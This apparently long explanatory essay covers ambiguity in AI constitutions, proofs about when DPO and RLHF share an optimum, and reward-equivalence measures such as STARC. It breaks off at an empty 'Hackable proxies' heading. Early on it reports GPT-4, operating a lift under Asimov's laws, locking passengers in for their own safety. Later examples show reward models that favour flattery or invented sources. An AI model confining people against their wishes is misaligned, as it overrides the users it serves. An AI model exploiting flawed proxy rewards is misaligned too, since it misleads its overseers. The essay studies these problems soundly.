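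Legal theorists disagree about whether to rely mainly on principles or on cases. Sunstein starts from cases and extends them by analogy. A standard objection is that any two cases resemble each other in infinitely many ways, so drawing an analogy requires some prior idea of which similarities matter. Sunstein eventually conceded that some theory is necessary. Ronald Dworkin starts from principles, because practices that serve the same value can look contradictory. Some believers think piety requires covering their heads in prayer and others think it requires uncovering them, so someone who saw only these examples could easily miss the value they share. Caputo concludes that principles and cases depend on each other.

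The combination still has gaps. Caputo acknowledges that a model generating example cases may stay close to a word's most ordinary meaning, which would leave edge cases uncovered. Someone would also have to determine how much weight each decision carries when decisions conflict. A list of decided cases, however long, is also finite, like the exercises Wittgenstein's teacher set.

### Measuring disagreement about a rule

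*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) begins with a dialogue in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. A passenger told GPT-4 that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple then asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later let them out, reasoning that longer confinement would do more harm than good. The law's wording does not rule out GPT-4's reading, although most people would probably call the confinement itself a harm.

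To measure such differences, He and colleagues took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and turned each into a rule about a response. Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each judged whether a chatbot's responses in real conversations with users complied with the rules.

The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a fraction p of the interpreters answer yes and the rest answer no, the entropy is

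−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when all the interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly between two readings. With five interpreters, a split of four to one gives about 0.72 and a split of three to two gives about 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The figure was above 85% for two of them, one about equality and protection from discrimination and one about desiring only humanity's benefit. The models also tended to interpret the rules differently. On average, all five leaned towards broad readings, based on a rule's purpose, over narrow ones, based on its text. But most read a few rules narrowly, including one against harming or offending non-Western cultural traditions.

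He and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to keep the rule's wording and tell all five models to interpret it in the same way. They wrote 12 interpretive strategies modelled on legal practice, including a broad and a narrow reading, and tested them on five rules that caused a lot of disagreement. On all five rules, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no guidance. Many strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

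The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. Here the 12 interpreters were a single Qwen model given a different instruction for each strategy. A smaller Qwen model received the rule and a few conversations on which the interpreters had disagreed, and proposed ten new wordings. The researchers kept the wording with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process until the improvement was negligible. In another version, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for wordings that produced agreement and stayed close to the original text. They tested the results on 5,000 new conversations. The table gives the best revisions of the five rules they studied.

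| The original required a response to... | The revision required it to... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect privacy, reputation, property and related rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
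| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

One dissenter out of 12 in every conversation would produce an average of 0.413. An average of 0.033 corresponds to one dissenter in about 8% of conversations.

The first three revisions turn a positive duty into a prohibition. A reply that contains only a soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so a strict reader could say it breaks the original rule, but nobody could say it condones torture. Some of the extra agreement probably came from changes like this, which make a rule easier to apply by requiring less. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each revision in the table the majority saw no substantial shift in meaning. But He and colleagues acknowledge that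 revisions can subtly change a rule, and that greater consistency doesn't guarantee a match with what the rule's author intended.

The same model served as all 12 interpreters in the rewriting experiment, so the revised wordings might also suit that model better than others. The researchers chose the strategies by judgement and only from legal sources. People from other ethical or political traditions might see room for disagreement that the 12 strategies did not reveal.

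### What might settle the meaning

Wittgenstein thought people could still follow rules correctly or incorrectly, and he traced the paradox to the assumption that they must interpret a rule every time they follow it. People follow a signpost because they have learned to react to it in a certain way, and because there is a custom of using signposts. If someone keeps asking them for a justification, they eventually run out of reasons and can only say "This is simply what I do". The pupil who writes 1004 is wrong by the standard of an established practice of adding, even if the pupil thinks the answer obeys the rule, and the teacher can use that practice to correct the pupil.

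The solution Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein also relies on other people. A community can say that Jones means addition by "plus" if Jones's answers agree with its own often enough. Crispin Wright (1984) argues that the community ultimately fares no better than an isolated speaker where objective meaning is concerned. A community, too, has worked through only finitely many sums.

Practice may be all people need for arithmetic, where they nearly always agree on how to apply the rules. It helps less with a disputed principle, because people disagree in the cases where a reader needs guidance. Wittgenstein asks who is right if two people react differently to the same order and the same training, but he offers no general formula for deciding.

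Precedent gives courts a way to create agreement where it was missing. A judge decides whether the rule covers bicycles, later judges follow the decision, and people can predict more and more of the remaining cases. The philosopher George Wilson similarly holds that what people mean by any expression becomes settled only over time, although critics reply that Kripke's sceptic can challenge this account too. Legal systems also have institutions that make precedents effective, such as higher courts that review how lower courts interpret the law. Luxi He and colleagues point out that constitutional AI has no comparable safeguards.

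Another option is to ask the people who wrote the specification what they meant. Wittgenstein accepts that a teacher who gave the order "+2" already knew that 1002 comes after 1000, in the sense that the teacher would have said so if asked. He also says that an unsure pupil can ask, and that the teacher should answer. The people who wrote an AI specification are usually available to answer questions, unlike those who wrote an old statute.

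Authors may have no answer ready for a case they never imagined. Hart called this the "relative indeterminacy of aim". Lawmakers do not know what facts will arise in the future, and they have not worked out what they would want if those facts arose. When a document has several authors, they might also agree on every word without sharing an intention. He and colleagues note that ambiguous wording makes a law easier to pass because each drafter can have a different preferred meaning in mind.

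### When the interpreter is part of the specification

Two developers could adopt the same constitution but use different judge models to compare answers. In the experiment with five judges, the rule about humanity's benefit divided the judges in more than 85% of conversations. Whenever the judges are divided, at least four of the ten possible pairs disagree, so the average pair must have disagreed about this rule in at least 34% of conversations. Developers who used two such judges would often train their models towards opposite verdicts on that rule. He and colleagues infer that changing the base model in constitutional AI could lead to significantly different results under the same rules. They measured judgements but did not train assistants on them, so how much of the difference would survive training is unknown.

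If the specification is only the text, the two developers share it. But where the text leaves a case open, it gives no basis for saying that either model follows it more faithfully, and a fidelity score would measure agreement with the grader. If the specification also includes the interpreter, disputed cases have definite answers, but the developers no longer share a specification because each has a different interpreter.

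The interpreter can't be the whole specification, because then it could never make a mistake. A judge model that approved of leaking a user's password under a rule about respecting privacy would be wrong, however consistently it did so. Hart's distinction suggests a reasonable compromise in which the ordinary meaning of the text governs the clear cases and the interpreter determines the rest. Two methods with different interpreters may then share a specification in some cases but not in others, and they will share less of it when its principles are more abstract.

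Before training, developers can check whether two interpreters read the specification the same way by having both judge the same sample of cases. If the interpreters disagree, a later difference between the models may have nothing to do with the training procedures. The same is true if one method uses decided cases and the other uses only the principles, because the cases add content. The mathematical comparison of DPO with RLHF largely avoids this problem by giving both methods the same set of preference judgments, already made by the same raters.

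## Proofs about when two preference-training methods share an objective

Developers can train a model on a set of preference comparisons with either RLHF, which needs a separate reward model, or DPO, which doesn't. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the two methods have the same optimum even though the methods minimise different formulas. Later papers disagree about when those assumptions hold and whether the proof needs others.

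### The best policy under a KL penalty

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF looks for the policy with the best balance between a high reward and closeness to the reference model. For a single prompt, it maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- y is a possible response, and Σ adds up the terms for all possible responses.
- π(y) is the probability of y under the policy.
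- π₀(y) is the probability of y under the reference model.
- r(y) is the reward for y.
- β is beta, the strength of the KL penalty.
- log is the natural logarithm.

The first sum is the policy's average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero if the policy matches the reference model exactly and positive otherwise.

To find the maximum, Rafailov and colleagues divide the expression by −β. The task is then to minimise

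Σ π(y) [log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − r(y)/β]

They define a particular policy, π⋆, by

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms of this definition gives log π₀(y) + r(y)/β = log π⋆(y) + log Z, so the expression to minimise becomes

Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π⋆(y)) − log Z

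Z does not depend on π. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π⋆, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are identical, so the best policy is π⋆. Its probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1. When β is small, even modest differences in reward change the probabilities a lot.

### From the best policy to the DPO loss

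Nobody can easily compute π⋆ for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. But the formula also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π⋆(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

The best policy therefore determines the reward, except for a constant that is the same for every response to a given prompt.

The next step needs an assumption about how rewards produce human choices. Both methods normally use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that people prefer response A to response B as

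σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. This assumes that one reward function describes everybody's choices, which is doubtful if groups of people want different things.

Only the difference between two rewards matters in this model, so the term β log Z cancels. Rafailov and colleagues can then replace the rewards with probabilities and treat the policy itself as the unknown. For a comparison in which the rater preferred response w to response l, the DPO loss is

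−log σ( β log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − β log(π(l) / π₀(l)) )

Training minimises the average of this loss over all comparisons. The quantity inside the outer brackets, called the margin, measures how much the policy has shifted towards w and away from l, compared with the reference model. Fitting a reward model uses the same loss, with r(w) − r(l) as the margin. A similar derivation works when raters rank several responses instead of choosing between two.

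DPO writes the reward in terms of a policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this formula can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. Adding such a constant changes neither the human choices that a reward function predicts nor its best policy. Each family of reward functions that differ only by these constants contains exactly one that fits DPO's formula.

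### An example with two responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8. A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and beta is 1.

For RLHF, suppose A's reward is 1 and B's is 0. Multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(r/β) gives 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 for A and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for B. These add up to 1.344, so the best policy gives A a probability of 0.544 / 1.344, or about 0.40. Rewards of 11 for A and 10 for B would lead to the same policy.

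For DPO, suppose that raters compare A and B many times. Under the Bradley–Terry model they prefer A in 73.1% of the comparisons and B in 26.9%. If m is the margin in favour of A, the average loss is

−0.731 log σ(m) − 0.269 log σ(−m)

This is lowest when σ(m) equals 0.731, which means m is 1. The reference model's odds of A against B are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and a margin of 1 multiplies them by 2.718 to give 0.68. Those odds correspond to a probability of about 0.40 for A, so DPO arrives at the same policy as RLHF.

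People prefer A 73% of the time, but both methods train a policy that produces B more often. This is because both methods adjust the reference model, which strongly favoured B, by an amount that depends on beta, and neither aims to copy the rate at which people prefer each response. If beta were 0.5, the best policy would give A a probability of 0.65, and if beta were 0.1, more than 0.999. Two DPO runs with different betas can therefore have optima further apart than those of DPO and RLHF with the same beta.

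### What the proof leaves open

The objective is an average over the training prompts, so a policy can be optimal on all of them and do anything on any other prompt. Even if DPO and RLHF both reached their shared optimum, the proof would not show that the two models behave alike out of distribution.

The comparisons also have to cover the possible responses. If nobody compares a third response, C, with A or B, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90 then has the same loss as one that gives them 0.40, 0.60 and 0. A reward model also learns nothing directly about C from these comparisons, so its score for C depends on how it generalises. The two methods may therefore treat such responses differently.

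Finally, training may stop short of the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2-large, an early OpenAI language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and labelled the preference pairs, so they could measure exactly how much reward each policy earned and how far it had moved from the reference model. DPO earned more reward at every distance from the reference model than PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO received the classifier's scores directly instead of learning a reward model. If both methods had reached the optimum, they would have earned the same reward at any given distance, so PPO must have stopped short of it.

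### Models that cannot represent the answer

The proof also assumes that the policy can take any form. Real networks have limited capacity, and developers sometimes freeze part of a model to save computing power. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a network can't represent the true reward or the best policy. They first assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so any difference between the methods comes from what the networks can represent. They judge each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

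| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either method can win |

An example with three responses shows why RLHF can do better when only the policy is limited. Two good responses have a reward of 1, and one bad response has a reward of 0. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The policy is restricted so that the log-probability of the bad response must lie exactly halfway between those of the two good ones. It can therefore make the bad response rare only by strongly favouring one good response over the other.

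With a beta of 0.1, RLHF makes this trade. It learns the correct rewards, then selects the highest-scoring available policy, which gives nearly all the probability to one good response and about 0.005% to the bad one. DPO instead selects the available policy that best predicts the comparisons. People are indifferent between the two good responses, so favouring either one makes the predictions worse. DPO's best available policy leaves all three probabilities at one third. The RLHF policy scores 0.89 and the DPO policy 0.67.

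The derivation explains this difference. RLHF minimises the KL divergence between the policy and π⋆, while DPO minimises errors in predicting comparisons. Both quantities are lowest at π⋆, but if π⋆ is unavailable, the policy that minimises one may not minimise the other.

The result reverses when the restriction applies to the reward model instead of the policy. The reward model must now score the bad response exactly halfway between the two good ones. The best such reward model gives all three the same score, so RLHF does not move the policy away from the reference model. An unrestricted DPO policy reaches the true optimum, splitting nearly all the probability between the two good responses, and scores 0.96.

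When neither network is expressive enough, RLHF and DPO still produce the same policy if the policy can express exactly the same rewards as the reward model, apart from constants. Otherwise, Shi and colleagues find examples where RLHF does better and others where DPO does. In one example, the reward model wrongly ranks the bad response between the two good ones. RLHF still does better than DPO because this mistake leads RLHF to favour one good response, and the probability of the bad one falls to about 24%.

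Online DPO, in which the policy being trained generates new pairs for labelling, can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the two networks have the same limits. But it can't always make up for a limited policy, even with a sampling method designed to make each DPO update resemble an RLHF update. The resemblance also weakens as rewards get larger.

It is unclear which row of the table describes commercial training. Reward models are often much smaller than policies. Shi and colleagues mention an OpenAI project with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. That would seem to favour DPO, but a policy's task is also harder. A reward model only has to score complete responses, whereas a policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability it gives each token has to reflect the value of everything that might follow. A policy may therefore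 need to be larger than a reward model just to do its task adequately.

Shi and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2-large, using a public dataset of safety preferences and a separate model as the source of true rewards. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, but worse when only the reward model was limited or when both were. They attribute the last result to an especially weak reward model. These results fit the theory, but the models were small, and in the condition with a good reward model, RLHF used the true rewards directly instead of learning them from comparisons.

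The authors also suggest that DPO beat PPO in the film review experiment because PPO's reward model was weak. But PPO also lost when it had the true reward, so its optimisation must have fallen short as well.

### Learning from a limited number of comparisons

DPO and RLHF can also differ when both networks can represent the answer but there are few comparisons to learn from. Shi and colleagues prove this for a simple task in which a response consists of two tokens, each with d measurable features. The reward is sparse, meaning that only k of the first token's features affect it, where k is much smaller than d. They assume that both methods start with the correct way to score the second token, and measure the average squared error in the predicted reward differences after n comparisons.

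- A reward model can reach an error of order k log d / n if it searches for a solution that uses only k features.
- DPO has an error of order d / n, and no way of estimating its policy can improve on this once n is large enough.

With 1,000 features, 10 of which matter, k log d is about 69. If we ignore constants, the reward model's error would be about one-fourteenth of DPO's.

DPO does worse because its policy has to account for the second token when it chooses the first. The value of a first token depends on its own reward and on the second tokens that the reference model would be likely to add, so it can involve all d features even if the reward involves only k. DPO has to learn this value, while the reward model only has to learn the reward. In a simpler setting, where the policy scores whole responses instead of generating them token by token, the two methods need the same number of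 comparisons.

The size of the gap depends on how sparse real preferences are. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that an effective reward model can use between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. If 50 of 1,000 features mattered, k log d would be about 345, and the advantage would shrink to a factor of about three.

Searching for the best set of k features is also usually impractical when there are many features. For a more efficient method, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error is at most of order √(k log d / n). Their lower limit on DPO's error applies when n is at least of order d², or about a million comparisons in this example. With that many comparisons, the guarantee for the efficient method is weaker than the one for DPO, so the theorem doesn't prove that the efficient method does better, although it may in practice.

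The proof doesn't directly cover responses of three or more tokens, although the authors expect the same reasoning to apply. In their experiments with GPT-2-large, which used between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards when data was scarce. So two methods can share an optimum while one needs much more data to get near it.

### Does the reference model have to agree with people?

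Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the original proof contains a hidden assumption. They claim that the two methods have the same objective if and only if, for every pair in the data, the best RLHF policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The formula for π⋆ shows when this happens:

log(π⋆(w) / π⋆(l)) = log(π₀(w) / π₀(l)) + (r(w) − r(l))/β

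The left side is positive if π⋆ favours the preferred response. The condition fails if the reference model disfavours that response so strongly that the reward term can't make up for it.

The example with two responses breaks this condition. The reference model contributes log(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39 and the reward contributes 1, for a total of −0.39, so the best RLHF policy gives A a lower probability than B even though most people prefer A. Both methods have the same optimum, with a probability of 0.40 for A, although DPO should have a different objective in this case according to Yang and colleagues' theorem.

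Yang and colleagues' proof mistakenly counts only the comparisons in which the rater preferred A. To show that the methods differ when the condition fails, they start from the RLHF optimum and raise the probability of A relative to B. They argue that this lowers the DPO loss, which would mean that the RLHF optimum was not the DPO optimum. Raising the margin from 1 to 1.5 does lower the loss on the comparisons they count, from 0.313 to 0.201, but it raises the loss on the comparisons in which the rater preferred B, from 1.313 to 1.701. With 73% of the labels favouring A and 27% favouring B, the average loss rises from 0.582 to 0.605.

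This part of the argument never uses the fact that the condition has failed, so it would also apply to a pair that meets the condition. That contradicts the other half of the proof, in which the methods agree when the condition holds. The other half relies on labels occurring in the proportions that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If the data contains both orders of a pair, the condition can't hold for every comparison, because π⋆ would have to favour both A over B and B over A.

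Suppose instead that every label favours A, even though people would choose B 27% of the time. The DPO loss is then −log σ(m), which keeps falling as the margin grows, so DPO has no finite optimum and training pushes the probability of A towards 1. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues describe DPO's optimum in this way, and they acknowledge that the algebra behind DPO works whether or not their condition holds. But with one-sided labels, the margin grows without limit in either case. If the reference model gave A and B equal probability, the condition would hold and the RLHF optimum for the true reward would give A a probability of 0.73, but DPO would still push that probability towards 1.

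A reward model has the same problem with one-sided labels. Its loss keeps falling as the difference between the two scores grows, and this growing difference makes RLHF push the probability of A towards 1 too. The two methods seem to diverge only if RLHF gets the true reward while DPO gets the one-sided labels, in which case they diverge because they receive different information.

One-sided labels are a realistic concern because preference datasets often contain each pair only once. A flexible enough network could fit every label perfectly and push all the margins towards infinity. In practice, what a network learns from one pair affects its predictions for similar pairs, and developers usually stop training before the margins become extreme. RLHF and DPO may stop at different points, which could make their policies differ. That difference would come from overfitting and early stopping,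 and wouldn't depend on whether the reference model agrees with people.

Several of Yang and colleagues' other points still hold. A policy can be optimal for RLHF and still favour the response that most people reject. They accept that this is the correct result of RLHF's trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. The same is true of DPO. Developers who dislike the result can lower beta, and in the example any beta below about 0.72 would make A more likely than B.

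A falling DPO loss can be misleading. The loss depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so it can fall steadily while the policy still favours the rejected response. To notice this, developers would have to check the probabilities the policy assigns to the two responses.

DPO's updates weaken as the policy improves on the reference model. Each pair's weight in an update is σ(−m), where m is the pair's current margin, so the weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the log-probability of the preferred response starts 47 below that of the rejected one. By the time the policy gives the two responses equal probability, the margin is 4.7 and the weight has fallen below 0.01, so training may end before the policy favours the preferred response. If people prefer that response only slightly, however, the shared optimum is far short of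 equal probability, and slow progress beyond it is not a fault.

Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in one dataset broke their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while the reference model's log-probability differences had a standard deviation of 46.69. Some of that spread probably comes from differences in length. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a long response usually has a much lower total than a short one, whatever its quality. The 45.5% figure therefore doesn't show that the model's preferences differed from people's on nearly half of the pairs.

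The researchers also deliberately worsened the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran preference training on the rest. They compared DPO with their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization, which adds a term that directly rewards the policy for favouring the preferred response. They measured each model's length-corrected win rate against a standard set of answers on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge answers to users' requests.

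| Share of data used to worsen the reference model | DPO | Constrained Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

DPO also left more pairs for which the policy had improved on the reference model but still favoured the rejected response. This supports the concern about weak updates, but it doesn't test whether DPO and RLHF are equivalent, because the researchers didn't train an RLHF model for comparison. The new method doesn't restore the equivalence either, because its extra term changes the objective, so its optimum generally differs from that of ordinary RLHF.

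### Comparing many methods at once

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to DPO, and it is often hard to tell whether a new one has a different objective or only a different derivation. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, introduces a procedure called Opal for comparing them. Opal starts with a score for each response. The margin between two responses is the difference between their scores, and Opal describes each method by what it does to this margin, using three operations:

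- **Add** gives each response a bonus or penalty. DPO uses this to subtract the reference model's log-probability.
- **Reweight** multiplies the margin by a number, such as an importance weight.
- **Link** applies a function to the margin, such as the logistic function in DPO's loss.

Opal can reduce a method to a standard form if the method meets three conditions. The added terms must come from scores for individual responses, the weights may depend on the prompt but not on the particular pair, and the link function must never reverse the order of two margins. Opal then merges all the operations of each type and shifts the scores so they add up to zero. If two methods have the same standard form, Gaikwad counts them as equivalent.

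To test whether margins come from individual scores, Opal takes any three responses a, b and c and adds the margins of a over b, b over c and c over a. If the margins do come from scores, each score is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero. Suppose a method puts a ahead of b by 2, b ahead of c by 3, and a ahead of c by 4. The total is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, so no set of scores could produce these margins. Gaikwad calls a concrete counterexample like this a witness.

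Gaikwad applied Opal to 33 methods and reduced 25 of them to 14 standard forms. Ten methods, including DPO, share the same form, though some have very different origins. Self-Play Preference Optimization, for example, comes from game theory and is designed to find a policy that no rival policy can beat, but Gaikwad argues that its margin can be rearranged into DPO's.

Gaikwad labels the other eight methods "irreducible". One is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. GRPO samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Gaikwad's example uses four responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only the first two, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the adjusted scores are 1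 and −1, a margin of 2.0. If the group contains all four, the standard deviation is about 0.44 and the margin between the same two responses falls to about 0.9. In DPO, the margin between two responses doesn't depend on which others are in the batch.

This proves that GRPO doesn't fit the standard form, but not that it produces a different ranking. The first response ranks above the second in both groups, and only the size of the gap between them changes.

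For three of the eight methods, "irreducible" means only that Opal can't describe them. RTO works on individual tokens, while PPO-based RLHF and ReMax reward each response separately without comparing pairs. Gaikwad says these methods are outside the framework and don't violate its conditions. Calling PPO-based RLHF irreducible therefore doesn't conflict with Rafailov and colleagues' proof that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum.

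Opal also defines equivalence coarsely. Gaikwad calls two methods equivalent if they rank responses in the same order and agree on which response in each pair is ahead. Equivalent methods can still make updates of different sizes and arrive at different network parameters. The formal proof treats identical rankings as if they implied identical scores, but doubling every score changes the scores without changing the ranking.

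Changing beta in DPO multiplies every margin by a positive number, so the order of the responses stays the same. DPO with a beta of 1 and DPO with a beta of 0.1 are therefore equivalent under the ranking definition. In the example with two responses, however, A has a probability of 0.40 with a beta of 1 and more than 0.999 with a beta of 0.1.

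## Proofs about proxies and partly implemented specifications

The proof about DPO and RLHF doesn't cover cases where the specification is only partly implemented, either because the training signal is a proxy that leaves out part of the specification or because training stops before reaching its optimum.

Suppose a specification requires helpfulness and honesty. One team grades its model on both but stops after a tenth of the planned training. Another team grades only helpfulness and trains until the score stops rising. Both models might follow the specification in 80% of test cases. More of the same training would probably bring the first model closer to the specification, but it could take the second further away if flattering answers score well.

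Whether the unfinished model is pursuing the specified objective depends on how strictly one takes the phrase. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the common belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. They argue that the belief is almost always false, because a trained model has three kinds of error:

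- Approximation error arises because the network can't represent the best possible model.
- Estimation error arises because developers train on a finite sample of cases, which differs from the situations the model will meet.
- Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best model for that sample.

By this standard, two methods could never share an objective, because no trained model fully satisfies its training objective. A looser standard requires only that training move the model towards the specification, which the first team's training still does. However, a model may learn the easy requirements long before the hard ones, so after a tenth of the training it won't necessarily have a tenth of each virtue.

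Maier and colleagues point out that estimation error, unlike the other two, changes the objective itself. If honesty and flattery never conflict in the training sample, the sample leaves honesty out of the objective, much as a careless grader would.

People can also disagree about whether the second team is pursuing the specified objective. One could say that it is pursuing part of the objective, since helpfulness is in the specification, or that it is pursuing a different one, since the full specification would sometimes give up helpfulness for honesty. Knowing when two objectives are the same would help settle this.

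### Rewards that rank policies alike

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each step an agent takes. A policy's value is the total it earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. Two reward functions can contain very different numbers and still rank every policy in the same order. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, cite a theorem by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate that identifies all the changes that preserve this ranking. There are three, which can be combined:

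- **Scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping** assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount on later rewards.
- **Redistribution** changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps the action's average reward the same.

Potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even when it looks like a change of goal. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 when a coding agent has written its tests but not its code, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets a bonus of 9 for writing the tests. If it writes the code next, it loses 10, which is worth 9 after discounting. If it stops there instead, it loses 1 at every later step, and these losses also add up to 9 after discounting. The losses cancel the bonus in both cases, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to write the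 tests and stop.

Scaling the reward can change the best policy when training includes a KL penalty, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient, beta.

### What behaviour leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how much unlimited data could reveal about a reward function. Demonstrations by a perfect expert show which action is best but reveal little about how the others compare. Suppose an expert always chooses an honest answer over an evasive one or a false one. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 respectively would explain this, but so would 10, 0 and 9. If the honest answer were unavailable, an agent with the first set of rewards would be evasive and an agent with the second would lie.

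If people compare options as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the rate at which they pick the worse option shows how much worse it is. Comparisons between all possible sequences of steps would then determine the reward of every step that can occur. Occasional mistakes are useful here because perfectly consistent raters would reveal only the order of the options. The result depends on people making mistakes exactly as the model assumes, which is unlikely.

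The remaining ambiguity is often harmless, because every reward function that fits the data may have the same best policy. But their best policies can differ if the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. A reward function that gives 10 for X and 0 for Y averages 5, and so does one that gives 0 for X and 10 for Y. If X becomes 90% likely after deployment, the first averages 9 and the second averages 1.

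Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data can't distinguish such redistributions, the learned reward could take any value for actions whose consequences have changed. Two methods could therefore fit the same data perfectly and share an objective in training but not in deployment. The theorem applies only when the reward depends on what happens after an action, so a grader who scores the action itself avoids this particular problem.

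Combining demonstrations with comparisons helps only if they leave different aspects of the objective undetermined. In a single environment, most kinds of data leave similar aspects undetermined, and the authors suggest that data from several environments would help more.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Reward models from two training runs will almost never rank every policy alike, so a measure of how much they differ is useful. Subtracting one model's rewards from the other's doesn't work. If one model outputs 0.001 times some reward and the other outputs −0.001 times the same reward, their outputs are very close, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

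STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", measures the distance between two reward functions after removing differences that don't affect how they rank policies. It converts each function to a standard form that cancels potential shaping and redistribution, then divides the result by a measure of its size to cancel scaling. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies alike. It also bounds the loss from replacing one policy with another that scores at least as high under the second function. That loss, measured by the first function as a share of its full range, is at most a constant times the distance. The worst possible loss is at least another constant times the distance, so when the distance is large, some such replacement causes a large loss.

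Skalse and colleagues tested such measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. One STARC measure had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for an earlier measure called EPIC. For a simulated robot arm, they could not compute the distance exactly, so they estimated it using samples. The estimated distance was 0.90 between two equivalent functions, where it should have been zero, and 1.71 between a function and its opposite.

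Two developers could use a distance like this to compare their reward models. Comparing either model with the specification is much harder, because nobody has a reward function for the specification.

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out examples instead. The *STARC* paper warns that this shows only that the model is accurate on examples like those, and optimising the reward changes which responses the policy produces. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of the reference model's answers are worth 1 and that the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining answer confidently invents a source and is worth 0, but the reward model gives it 2. The reward model's average error is still only 0.002.

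The best policy under the usual RLHF formula invents sources in 0.3% of its answers when beta is 1 and in 96% when beta is 0.1. At the lower beta, training produces mostly the one kind of answer that the reward model scores wrongly, although a test on 1,000 of the reference model's answers would probably have shown at most a few such errors.

### Hackable proxies

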